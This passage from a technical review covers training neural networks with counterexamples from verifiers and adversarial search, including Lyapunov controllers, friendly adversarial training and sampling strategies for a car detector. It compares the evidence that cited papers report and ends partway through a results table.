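Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, report that running the exact search inside training scales poorly to large networks. Their alternative calculates, layer by layer, linear limits on the values the network can produce anywhere in the input region. These limits give an upper bound on the worst violation. Training reduces this bound along with the ordinary error, without needing counterexamples.

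Such a bound is usually too pessimistic, because it allows for combinations of values that no real input produces. In this respect it resembles the relaxed searches that Finley and Joachims found more robust than greedy ones. Because the bound is quick to calculate, Giraud and colleagues could use it on grids with up to 793 buses. They substantially reduced the worst violations and were the first to verify every operating constraint for networks of this scale. Training can therefore sometimes reduce the worst case without identifying the input that causes it.

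Other researchers still add the worst point itself. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, trains a network to imitate a known function, such as a control law that would take too long to compute in operation. In each round, a global optimiser finds the input with the largest error, and the method adds it to the training set. Because the worst error may rise from one round to the next, the method returns the best network from any round, rather than the last one, if the computing budget runs out. The loss can also include a small penalty on the average squared error, to stop the network from fitting the extreme points at the expense of the rest.

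### Why a milder violation may be easier to learn from

Overfitting to extreme points is also a concern in adversarial training, which makes image classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes in their inputs. For each training image, PGD searches for a slight alteration that maximizes the classifier's error. The classifier then trains on the altered image with the original label. Each round is a single weight update, and training takes many thousands of rounds.

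Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that the worst altered images can harm training. The network may represent a cat image altered as far as the rules permit much as it represents a typical dog. It must then learn to label this image "cat" and similar images of real dogs "dog". Altered images from the two classes mix, and no simple boundary separates them.

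Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for the mildest clear mistake. Among the altered images x′ of an image with correct label y, it aims to solve

minimise ℓ(x′, y) subject to ℓ(x′, y) − min ℓ(x′, k) ≥ ρ

where ℓ(x′, k) is the loss if k were the correct label, and the inner minimum runs over all labels k. The constraint requires the network to prefer a wrong label by at least ρ. Without it, the minimisation would return an image that the network already classifies correctly.

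Zhang and colleagues approximate this by stopping PGD early. They check the network's answer before each step, and once it is wrong, PGD takes τ more steps and stops. With τ = 0, it returns the first misclassified image it reaches, much as an early-exit verifier returns the first counterexample. With τ equal to the maximum number of steps, it is ordinary PGD. If the network never makes a mistake, PGD takes all its steps, and training still uses the resulting image.

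Early in training, one or two PGD steps may be enough to cause a mistake. As the network becomes more resistant, PGD needs more steps, so the training images become harder without a preset schedule. Stopping at the first mistake also saves computing time, because every step requires a backward pass through the network.

To check the explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and plotted the output of its seventh layer. The two classes formed separate groups for unaltered images but overlapped heavily for images altered by all 20 steps of PGD. They overlapped much less when PGD stopped at the first mistake. The plots show that the classes mix, but they don't establish that this mixing causes the drop in accuracy.

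Varying τ gives more direct evidence. As τ increased, accuracy on ordinary images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images rose at first but levelled off after about two extra steps. Beyond that point, worse violations further reduced accuracy on ordinary images without making the network more resistant to the tested attacks.

Friendly training had the greatest advantage over standard adversarial training when large changes to the input were allowed. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, standard adversarial training failed once the permitted change exceeded about 0.06 per pixel. Friendly training still worked at larger limits, although the version with τ = 3 also began to deteriorate above 0.09.

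On a larger network, friendly training reached 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 46.1% under a 20-step PGD attack. Standard adversarial training reached 87.3% and 45.8%. On this evidence, milder counterexamples reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary images without weakening robustness. But Zhang and colleagues took the figures for the standard method from an earlier publication instead of retraining that network.

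### What a stronger attack found

Borrowing baseline results from other papers turned out to be a serious problem in this field. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the training settings of more than twenty studies and found them highly inconsistent. A slightly different value of weight decay, a routine setting that keeps weights small, could change accuracy under attack by more than seven percentage points. Differences that large can easily hide the effect of a new method or be mistaken for one.

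Pang and colleagues therefore retested early-stopped PGD with all other settings fixed. They trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 using three schedules that increased τ by one at two points during training. They also tested the networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is stronger than PGD alone.

| Training method | Ordinary images | 10-step PGD attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
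| Full PGD | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Early-stopped PGD, three schedules | 85.7–86.6% | 52.7–53.2% | 46.0–46.6% |

The networks did gain three to four percentage points on ordinary images. Under PGD they lost less than one point, which is consistent with the finding that robustness hardly suffers, but under AutoAttack they lost about two points or more on every schedule. Training on milder examples had left violations that PGD tended to miss but a stronger search could find.

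Early stopping therefore reduced robustness somewhat but raised ordinary accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the classifier will be used, and Pang and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other datasets.

The repairs by Boetius and colleagues did not face this trade-off, probably because their loop could end only with a proof. In such a loop, a poor choice of counterexample adds rounds. Adversarial training stops after a set number of updates without a proof, so any violations it has not corrected by then remain in the finished network.

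## Feeding back several counterexamples per round

Boetius and colleagues set every search to return a single counterexample, so their experiments don't show whether returning several would have reduced the number of rounds. Many search tools find several violations in one run, and researchers who train neural Lyapunov functions usually feed them all back into training. Their reasons are plausible, but they have rarely tested them by varying only the number of counterexamples.

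### Where the extra counterexamples come from

The simplest source of several counterexamples per round is a specification with several properties. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues search for a violation of each property separately, so one round can produce a counterexample for every property the network violates.

Checking a single property can also produce many counterexamples. A mixed-integer solver may find milder violations on its way to the worst one, and Dai and colleagues keep these too. Finding them takes no extra search time, but they may all come from the same part of the region.

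PGD can find several counterexamples if it starts from several random inputs. A graphics processor can update hundreds of inputs at once, so the additional runs take little extra time. Some runs will find nothing, though, and others will end at the same point.

The most systematic source of multiple counterexamples is the structure of a ReLU network. Yarbrough and colleagues' tool, Hyperlyve, returns a counterexample from each failing linear piece of the network.

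In all these cases, a search has to find each counterexample. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes another way to enlarge the training data, by sampling points near a counterexample the verifier has already found.

### When a longer list saves rounds

Suppose a network has one input, and its output must never be negative. The network violates this property on four separate intervals, where its output is −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The number of retraining rounds depends on how far from its counterexample each correction changes the output.

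At one extreme, each of the four intervals is controlled by its own weight, and changing one weight doesn't affect the other intervals. A loop that feeds back one counterexample per round then needs four rounds, or k rounds for k intervals, even if it always picks the worst violation. Feeding back one point from each interval takes only one round, but four points from the same interval would be no better than a single point.

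At the other extreme, the four intervals share a cause, such as a bias that makes the output too low everywhere. Correcting the worst violation raises the bias by 0.4, which repairs all four intervals. If the search returns the mildest violation first, retraining raises the bias by only 0.1, and the loop may again take four rounds. A list with one point from each interval always includes the worst violation, so retraining on the list takes one round here too, although three of its points are unnecessary.

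A longer list can therefore cover failures that a single correction would miss, and it is more likely to include a severe violation. The one-weight model θ − x illustrates the second benefit. One random counterexample per round halves the distance from θ to the right answer on average. With m random counterexamples, retraining raises θ to the largest of them, and the average distance shrinks to 1/(m + 1) of what it was. Reducing the expected distance from 1 to below 0.001 takes ten rounds with one counterexample per round, four with eight and two with 99. Most of the saving comes from the first few extra counterexamples.

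### A growing list or only the worst case

Dai and colleagues built two training procedures around the same solver. Both adjust the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. Each round begins with two searches for the states that most violate the requirements on V, one for the requirement that V be positive and one for the requirement that it decrease.

The first procedure keeps a training set for each requirement. When the solver finds violations, the procedure adds them to the matching set. A norm combines the violations over both sets into a single loss, which gradient descent reduces until no violations remain or it reaches a maximum number of passes. The solver then searches again.

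The second procedure keeps no training set and uses the sum of the two largest violations anywhere in the region as its loss. To get a gradient, it holds the on-off decisions and active constraints fixed at the two worst states, much as Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis did for power grids. It then takes one step along the gradient and solves both search problems again. The gradient is well defined only if a tiny change in the weights leaves those decisions and active constraints unchanged.

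| System | State variables | Growing training sets | Largest violations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

These times are averages over ten runs of each procedure, or three for the three-dimensional quadrotor, on fairly small regions. The growing sets were much faster on the pendulum, probably because they allow many gradient steps per search, whereas the second procedure searches again after every step. On the planar quadrotor, the average for the growing sets leaves out two runs that reached a six-hour limit. Without those runs, it is about the same as the second procedure's average, but counting each as six hours would raise it to more than an hour.

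On the planar quadrotor, the loss fell steadily with the second procedure but swung wildly with the growing sets. Dai and colleagues attribute the swings to overfitting to the previous round's training set. More counterexamples per round might reduce such overfitting by covering more of the state space. This comparison isn't enough to tell, because the two procedures differ in how many counterexamples they use, whether they keep old ones and how many steps they take between searches. But growing sets don't guarantee success, since only the second procedure found a solution in twelve dimensions.

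### Large batches and a late proof

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) remove the slow solver from training. In each round, they pick many random states in a box around the target and use PGD to move each one towards a larger violation. They add all these states to a growing training set and make several passes over it. States that violate nothing add nothing to this part of the loss, so they do little harm. The box starts small and expands during training.

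Yang and colleagues check the network with a verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. The verifier runs on a graphics processor, calculating bounds and splitting the region wherever they are too loose. The researchers repeat the check with different limits on V, using bisection to find the largest area over which the verifier can certify stability.

Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 39 seconds for a vehicle following a path and 1.1 hours for a planar quadrotor. In two harder tasks, the controller received only partial sensor readings, so another network had to estimate the state. Verification then took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor. These were the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers of this kind. In the simpler pendulum and vehicle tasks, the certified areas contained all those found by three earlier methods.

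PGD was therefore good enough to guide training on systems with up to eight variables. It is unclear how much the large batches contributed, because Yang and colleagues also relaxed the requirement on V. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, even at states from which the system might never reach the target. If a network cannot satisfy that requirement, adding counterexamples does not help. Under the earlier requirement, PGD kept finding counterexamples in both quadrotor tasks, and verification was impossible. When V had to fall only inside the area to be certified, PGD soon stopped finding counterexamples during training on the harder quadrotor task.

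Leaving the verifier until the end can also fail if PGD misses too many counterexamples. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) relied mainly on a gradient-based search during training but kept a mixed-integer verifier as a last resort. In ablation experiments, which test a method with parts removed, they found that both tools were critical to the method's success.

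Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that training from a poor starting point cannot easily remove counterexamples, which accumulate until training fails. They therefore begin with a separate stage that gives V roughly the right shape, and use PGD counterexamples only for the small corrections that remain.

### One counterexample for each linear piece

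Hyperlyve finds the pieces on which V is linear by moving from one to the next. From inside a piece, it crosses each side in turn and checks whether there is a new piece beyond. Each crossing switches at least one unit on or off. In a deep network, each layer subdivides the pieces from the layer before. Each piece can be subdivided independently, so many processors can work at once.

The tool then checks both Lyapunov conditions on every piece. Since V is linear on each piece, the tool only has to check the corners to tell whether V is positive. To check that V falls, it first runs a quick local search from the centre of the piece. If that finds no violation, it splits the piece and calculates bounds until it has either a proof or a counterexample. The slope of V is constant on each piece, so only the system's equations of motion can complicate this step.

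In one example, a network with eight hidden units divided the region into 16 pieces, ten of which contained violations, so a single round supplied counterexamples from ten places. The fifteen counterexamples for the pendulum came from a larger V, with three hidden layers.

Counterexamples to positivity include the worst point in each failing piece, because that point is a corner. Where V fails to decrease, Yarbrough and colleagues run a local optimiser before retraining. It may miss the worst violation in a piece, but the resulting list still covers every failing piece and avoids many of the mildest violations.

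They compared the whole training loop with Li and colleagues' method and two other tools that learn Lyapunov functions, Fossil and LyZNet. Each run had a one-hour limit. The times below are averages over successful runs, and those for Li and colleagues' method include the first training stage.

| System | State variables | Hyperlyve | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
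| Polynomial system | 2 | 8.3 s | 11.6 s | 225 s | 410 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 11 s | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 43 s | timed out | 251 s | 425 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 3,194 s | timed out | timed out | failed |
| Small epidemic model | 3 | 7.0 s | 2.6 s | 150 s | not run |
| Large epidemic model | 10 | 77 s | timed out | not run | not run |

Hyperlyve was the fastest except on the smallest problems, such as the three-variable epidemic model. However, the networks differed in size and design. Hyperlyve and Fossil also had to certify the whole of a given region, while the other two methods certified a region they found themselves.

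Hyperlyve also verifies very quickly, which could explain much of its lead. In a separate test, it took 143 seconds to prove that a finished Lyapunov function for the robot arm was valid. Neither α,β-CROWN nor VibeCheck, another leading verifier, managed this within an hour. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that a counterexample from every failing piece improves training, but none of their ablations separates this effect from that of faster verification. To do so, they would have to run Hyperlyve in full but pass only one of its counterexamples to the training program each round.

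### The cost of a longer list

Finding every counterexample takes longer than finding the first. Yarbrough and colleagues measured both times on networks from early and late in training.

| Network | Counterexamples | Time to find the first | Time to check every piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, early | 7 | 2.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Pendulum, late | 2 | 1.9 s | 5.7 s |
| Lorenz system, early | 221 | 2.4 s | 11.8 s |
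| Lorenz system, late | 1 | 2.7 s | 11.8 s |
| Robot arm, early | 545 | 2.4 s | 136.2 s |
| Robot arm, late | 1 | 13.2 s | 124.9 s |

For the early Lorenz network, searching for about nine more seconds yielded another 220 counterexamples, which is little extra time if retraining takes minutes. The full search is harder to justify for the robot arm. If retraining took ten minutes, the full search would save time as long as it removed more than about 18% of the rounds. If retraining took ten seconds, it would have to cut the number of rounds to about a twelfth to save time.

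Late in training, the full search of the robot arm's network ran for nearly two minutes after finding the first counterexample and found no others. Hyperlyve can stop at the first counterexample, so a loop could collect all of them early in training and switch to stopping at the first once each search finds only a few. The final proof would still have to cover every piece.

Each pass over the data during retraining also takes longer as the list grows, though a few hundred extra points are unlikely to add much time for small Lyapunov networks. Satisfying all of them at once may be harder, as Li and colleagues found when training began from a poor V.

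Some of the extra points may also be near-duplicates. Several PGD runs can converge to the same worst point, and neighbouring pieces of a ReLU network share corners and sides, so their counterexamples may nearly coincide. A duplicate adds computation but no new information to a constrained problem, and in an averaged loss it also gives more weight to the failure it repeats. If nine out of ten counterexamples lie around one failure and all ten have similar violation sizes, that failure accounts for about 90% of the loss, and retraining may neglect the tenth.

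### Changing the number alone

In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) come closest to testing the effect of the number of counterexamples alone. They train a network to mark out a set of safe states for a drone with a pendulum balanced on top, a system with ten state variables. At every state on the edge of this set, the drone's motors must be strong enough to keep the system from leaving it. A counterexample is an edge state where the motors are too weak to do this.

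In each round, PGD moves a batch of states along the edge towards larger violations. The training program then takes one gradient step on the worst of them. Liu and colleagues varied the batch size and measured how long training took to bring the loss below a fixed threshold.

| Batch size | Training time |
|---|---|
| 1 | did not finish |
| 10 | 2.50 hours |
| 50 | 1.88 hours |
| 100 | 1.88 hours |
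| 500 | 11.00 hours |

Liu and colleagues attribute the slowdown at 500 mainly to the time needed to sample so many starting points on the edge of the safe set. They report only one training time for each batch size, and chance can affect it greatly. In five separate runs with batches of 500 that differed only in random seed, training took 14 hours on average, give or take 4. The gap between 10 and 50 may therefore be chance. The failure with a single state and the slowdown at 500 are harder to attribute to chance.

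They offer two reasons why small batches do badly. One is deadlock, in which correcting one state creates a violation at another, so training may go back and forth between them. A batch that contains both states encourages progress on both. The other is that a single PGD run may stop far from the worst violation, where the gradient can push the weights in an unhelpful direction. Averaging over many states reduces this error.

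This loop is especially prone to deadlock because each step uses only the current batch, so a state that training has just corrected can drop out and fail again. Boetius and colleagues kept every counterexample and repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks, using an early-exit verifier and adding one new counterexample per round. One new counterexample per round can therefore be enough when the loop keeps the old ones.

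A larger batch also gives the search more chances to find a severe violation, because PGD starts from 50 states instead of one. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of training on more counterexamples from the benefit of training on more severe ones. A cleaner test would run 50 searches every time and vary only how many of the results are passed to the training program.

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) also trained a network to mark out safe states, but they varied where the counterexamples came from and kept the other settings fixed. One version drew candidate states from areas it estimated to contain violations, and the other drew them at random from the whole state space. Both discarded candidates that violated nothing. For a pendulum, the targeted version reached a proof after 1,563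 iterations on average, compared with 1,934 for the random one. For a robot arm with six state variables, the targeted version needed 2,129, while the random version had not reached a proof after 5,000. But random draws hit fewer violations as training shrinks the failing areas, so the random version probably also had fewer counterexamples to train on.

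## Adding points around each counterexample

Finding more counterexamples usually requires a longer search, but sampling points around an existing one takes almost no time. Several groups therefore add these nearby points to the training data in every round, hoping to correct the network across the whole failing area instead of at a single point.

### Correcting a point but not its surroundings

Suppose a network with one input must never produce a negative output, but its output is −0.2 for every input between 0.4 and 0.6. The search returns 0.5. With three ReLUs, the network can add a narrow peak to its output, centred on 0.5 and reaching zero at 0.49 and 0.51. If the peak is 0.2001 high, the output at 0.5 rises to 0.0001, just enough to satisfy the property there. At 0.501 the output is still about −0.02, and at 0.52 it has not changed. The next search may return a point right beside the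 first, and the loop could continue for thousands of rounds.

A real network would probably make a broader correction, but the problem still occurs in milder forms. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, warn that a network can overfit when it receives only one or two counterexamples at a time. The verifier then often finds a long series of counterexamples close to one another. Their verifier returns at most two per round, one for each Lyapunov condition, so they add 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each.

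In the example above, one narrow peak would no longer fit the training data if 0.47, 0.501 and 0.52 were added. Raising the output across the whole interval would probably be easier to learn than a separate peak for each point. The network could still learn separate peaks, so adding neighbouring points makes overfitting harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Where to put the neighbours

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, also use 20 neighbours. They use neural networks to prove string stability, which means a disturbance does not grow as it passes along a chain of vehicles, drones or power inverters. They make each neighbour by adding Gaussian noise to the counterexample, but do not report the scale of the noise.

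*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* applies the idea to a spacecraft that must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. The paper doesn't give the number of neighbours or their distance from the counterexample. The training procedure also guards against overfitting by cutting the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 after training the first network, so that each retraining step changes the weights much less.

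Neighbours that are too close to the counterexample are near-duplicates, so adding them does little except give it more weight. If they are too far away, most miss the failing area, and more of them miss as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the violations fill a box around the counterexample, and the neighbours come from a box twice as wide in every direction. With two inputs, a quarter of the neighbours violate the property, or about five out of 20. With twelve inputs, as for a three-dimensional quadrotor, only one in 4,096 does, so a batch of 20 has about a 0.5% chance of containing one.

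One solution is to measure the failing area first, as Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis did for power grids. Another is to follow the gradient from the counterexample towards larger violations and add points along that path to the training data. The tool Fossil, which *FOSSIL* (2021) introduced for finding Lyapunov functions and related certificates, does this as well as adding random neighbours. Points on the path are far more likely than random points to stay inside a small failing area, and some should be more severe violations than the original.

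Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) kept dedicated routines in *Fossil 2.0* for passing information between the verifier and the training program. They say the loop's performance depends on how well this exchange works.

### Conditions that need no label

Neighbours of a counterexample are easy to use for Lyapunov functions because the training program can check the conditions at any state without a target value for V. The program needs a model of the system, however, because a recording of a real machine contains no next state for points the machine never visited. Zhou and colleagues therefore train another network to predict the next state.

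A neighbour need not be a counterexample itself. Many losses ignore states that satisfy the conditions, but Abate and colleagues use one that gives such states a small reward. For the condition that V must fall, the loss at a state is

p if p ≥ 0, and a · p if p < 0

where p is the rate of change of V plus a margin of 0.01, and a is a small positive constant. A neighbour at which V already falls fast enough has a negative p, so training can still reduce the loss by making V fall faster there. Harmless neighbours therefore have some influence on the weights, though much less than violations.

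Checking a barrier certificate is slightly more complicated. This is a function B that proves that a system starting in one set of states never enters an unsafe set. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, use three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- B does not increase along a trajectory at any state where B(x) = 0

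The condition a neighbour must satisfy depends on where it lies. For example, a point sampled around a faulty starting state may fall just outside the starting set, where B does not have to be negative. Peruffo and colleagues keep separate batches of training points for the starting set, the unsafe set and the whole state space, and add each counterexample to the matching batch.

The third condition also depends on the current weights, since these determine where B is zero. B is almost never exactly zero at a random point, so Peruffo and colleagues apply the condition in a narrow belt where B is close to zero. A neighbour inside the belt may be outside it after the next update. The researchers found that training could remove the penalty without correcting anything, by moving the belt away from all the training points. They changed the loss to reward points that lie in the belt and satisfy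 the condition.

### When a copied label is wrong

An image classifier normally trains on labelled images, so each neighbour needs a label. Copying the counterexample's label is safe if the specification requires the same answer throughout the neighbourhood. In the digit repairs by Boetius and colleagues, for instance, any neighbour within the permitted change to the chosen image could take that image's label.

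Beyond such a region, a neighbour may belong to another class. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is at 0, and the counterexample is at 0.1. If the neighbours come from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of them, or three in 20, would fall on the other side of the boundary and have the wrong label. Training on them would teach the network new mistakes near the boundary, and the verifier would miss any that the specification doesn't cover.

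Taking labels from the original network, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did for random ACAS Xu inputs, does not solve this, because that network is likely to be wrong near a counterexample too.

If the training loss directly penalises violations of a logical property such as φ2, no one has to decide which turn would be best. But the penalty does not specify the correct advisory, so it cannot by itself preserve the rest of the network's behaviour.

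### Generating an output from the property

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, use the property to create labels. They train with the ordinary squared error, so every new input needs a complete output. For a counterexample with output y, they look for the smallest change s that makes the output acceptable:

minimise s₁² + … + s_m² subject to y + s being an allowed output

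In Zavatteri and colleagues' simplest example, any input of zero or less must produce an output of zero or less. The network produces 10 for the input −3. The smallest correction is −10, so the new training pair is (−3, 0). Any negative output would also be allowed, but they choose the closest allowed output to stay near the original data and limit side effects.

The main experiment involves a household robot whose network takes in 28 facts about a room, such as the distance to the nearest child, and rates how appropriate each of eight actions would be. One property requires mopping to have the lowest rating whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. Suppose mopping has a rating of 0.5, another action has 0.3 and the rest are higher. The smallest correction sets both to 0.4, so the label also changes the other action's rating, even though only the mopping rating needed correcting.

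An allowed output can still be incorrect. The robot's original training data came from human ratings, which broke the mopping rule in about three quarters of the scenes with a child that close. The generated labels therefore conflict with some of the original data.

Zavatteri and colleagues then make 20 noisy copies of each corrected pair and keep only those that satisfy the property. This avoids solving the minimisation problem again for each copy. A round can have up to 50 counterexamples, so it could add as many as 1,050 pairs. For one network, rounds with 50 counterexamples added between 205 and 386 pairs, so only 16% to 34% of the noisy copies satisfied the property.

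The filter may also undo some of the benefit of choosing the smallest change. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, while all the robot's inputs and outputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so many copies are not close neighbours. The noise also changes the labels. For example, if Gaussian noise of this size is added to the output of the corrected pair (−3, 0), the filter keeps only copies with outputs of zero or less, which average about −0.8. A network trained with squared error tends to learn the average label, so it would overshoot the smallest correction by 0.8. This works like a margin and may help the network satisfy the property, but 0.8 is a very large margin for ratings that run from 0 to 1.

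The test results are mixed. With the mopping rule, the average squared error on the original test data started between 0.059 and 0.066 and ended between 0.061 and 0.067. A second property compared the ratings for mopping in a scene with a person nearby and a scene with an animal nearby. The three runs that added the most pairs for this property added between 29,342 and 118,480, compared with 8,840 in the original training set, and their error rose from about 0.06 to between 0.105 and 0.161. However, one run with the mopping rule added 20,826 pairs and ended at 0.067, so adding many generated pairs does not always raise the error much. The three runs with high error also took the most rounds for their property, and whatever made the property hard to satisfy may also have raised the error.

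In the longest run, which lasted more than 14 hours, correcting counterexamples and sampling points around them took less than six seconds in total. Retraining took nearly all the time, because each round started again from random weights with a larger dataset.

### Do neighbours reduce the number of rounds?

The number of rounds varies widely among these methods.

| Work | Neighbours per counterexample | Spread | Rounds |
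|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues | 20 | not reported | 3 in one example |
| *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* | not reported | not reported | 1 to 10 in successful runs |
| Zhou and colleagues | 20 | Gaussian noise, scale not reported | 2, 3 and 6 in three systems |
| Zavatteri and colleagues | up to 20 | noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 2 to 136 |

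These figures do not show whether neighbours help, because the tasks, networks and verifiers all differ. None of the four works reports a run without neighbours or compares different numbers of them. Zavatteri and colleagues say, without giving measurements, that the size of the noise affects how many copies survive the filter but not whether the method converges. The case for adding neighbours therefore rests on the papers' reasoning about overfitting. The spacecraft and string-stability papers share an author and explain the step in nearly the same words, so their reasoning is not fully independent.

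Comparisons with other methods do not settle the question either. Abate and colleagues found Lyapunov functions for regions with a radius of at least 100, while an earlier neural method timed out when the radius was larger than 1. But they also used a different network design and solver, either of which could account for the gain. On the spacecraft task, all the runs reached the 12-hour limit for the two largest starting areas tested with a single certificate, even with neighbours added. Dividing the task among several certificates solved both.

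Adding neighbouring points is not always necessary. One counterexample per round was enough for the ACAS Xu repairs by Boetius and colleagues. Neighbours are more likely to help when a flexible network corrects only a small area around each counterexample. A series of counterexamples close together would be a sign of this.

A useful experiment would vary the number and spread of the neighbours while keeping the starting weights and the amount of retraining fixed. It would also include a version that repeats each counterexample 21 times instead of adding 20 neighbours. If repetition needed as few rounds as adding neighbours, the benefit would come from the extra weight on the counterexample rather than from information about its surroundings.

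## Spreading counterexamples across the input space

Retraining on points sampled around one counterexample may leave unrelated failures elsewhere uncorrected. Some researchers therefore spread counterexamples out, either by searching the input space evenly or by rejecting any counterexample too close to one they already have.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues compared these strategies directly in an early paper, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018). They retrained squeezeDet, a neural network for self-driving cars that draws a box around each car in an image. They did not use a verifier, so their results mainly concern unseen violations.

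### A generator of road scenes

Dreossi and colleagues made their own images by pasting pictures of cars onto pictures of roads, so they knew the correct box for each car without labeling images by hand. Their generator had 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, and each image contained one to three cars.

Fourteen numbers describe a scene. Four of them identify the background and the car models, six give the cars' positions, and the last four set the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the image. The distance between two scenes is

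d = (number of differences in background and car models) + (Euclidean distance between the other ten numbers)

Two scenes with the same background but slightly different car positions were 0.48 apart. Changing only the background and one car model gave a distance of 2.

A scene counts as a counterexample if the detector's precision or recall on it is below 75%. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. If a scene has two cars and the detector draws only one box, which is correct, precision is 100% but recall is 50%, so the scene is a counterexample.

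### Four ways to search

The simplest of the four samplers picks scenes uniformly at random. Random points tend to form clumps and leave gaps, which a Halton sequence is meant to avoid. In one dimension, the sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, so each new point falls in a gap left by earlier ones. Each further dimension uses fractions based on a different prime, such as 3 or 5.

Cross-entropy sampling does nearly the opposite. It draws scenes from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards the scenes that came closest to the goal, and draws again, so later scenes tend to cluster around failures it has already found. The fourth sampler picks scenes at random but requires all its counterexamples to be at least 0.5 apart.

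The original training set contained 1,500 random scenes. The detector had a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 98.4% on 750 other random scenes. Dreossi and colleagues then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each sampler, adding 750 to the training set and using the other 750 as a test set. A fifth test set mixed counterexamples from all four samplers. For comparison, they tried ordinary augmentation, which cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original images.

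The table shows the gains they report, in percentage points, averaged over the five test sets.

| Images added | Precision gain | Recall gain | Search time per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.43 | 14.56 | 30 s |
| Halton sequence | 16.05 | 14.57 | 92 s |
| Cross-entropy | 16.11 | 6.18 | not reported |
| Random with minimum distance | 14.95 | 14.26 | 55 s |
| Ordinary augmentation | 4.91 | 4.46 | no search |

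All four samplers did better than ordinary augmentation, although cross-entropy's advantage in recall was small. But cropping and blurring old images adds no new cars, backgrounds or arrangements. A fairer baseline would have added 750 new random scenes, whether or not the detector failed on them. Without it, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from choosing failures and how much from having more scenes.

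### Is diversity the reason?

Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the Halton sequence tends to do best on precision and recall together, and they credit the diversity of its scenes. The evidence for this is weak.

The Halton sequence's reported average recall gain of 14.57 points appears to be wrong, because the paper's results for the individual test sets average 13.3. (The other averages match the individual results, apart from rounding.) With the corrected figure, the Halton sequence is 1.6 points better than random sampling in precision but about 1.3 points worse in recall. Differences this small could be due to chance, since all the results are averages over five experiments and the paper doesn't report how much those experiments varied. At the reported speeds, collecting 1,500 counterexamples would take about 38 hours with the Halton sequence, compared with 12.5 hours with random sampling.

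The sampler with a minimum distance should test diversity more directly, but its distance rule was probably too weak to make much difference. Its gains were within about half a point of random sampling's, which is therefore only weak evidence against diversity. Any change of background or car model puts two scenes at least 1 apart, so the rule can reject a scene only if it has the same background and the same cars as an earlier counterexample. If the generator picks uniformly, two scenes with one car each match about once in 1,260 pairs, and scenes with more cars match far less often. Failures probably favour certain cars and backgrounds, which would make matches more common, but the rule still seems to have rejected very little, since random sampling found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts and the version with the distance rule found 96.

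The Halton sequence found 287 failures in the same number of attempts, which is hard to explain by better coverage. If 1% of all scenes are failures, about 1% of evenly spread scenes should be failures too. A rate nearly three times as high suggests that the Halton sampler oversampled certain kinds of scene, perhaps because 10,000 points are too few to fill fourteen dimensions evenly. The higher rate is also hard to reconcile with the search times, since a sampler that finds failures more often should need less time to find each one. The Halton results may therefore be due more to which scenes the sampler happened to visit than to diversity.

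### How far each correction carries

The individual results are more informative than the averages because they show how well training on one sampler's counterexamples corrects failures found by another. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in per cent.

| Images added | Random failures | Halton failures | Cross-entropy failures | Minimum-distance failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 / 74.3 | 62.8 / 75.6 | 37.2 / 48.7 | 74.3 / 83.7 |
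| Ordinary augmentation | 69.1 / 80.8 | 68.2 / 79.9 | 39.2 / 51.2 | 78.2 / 87.7 |
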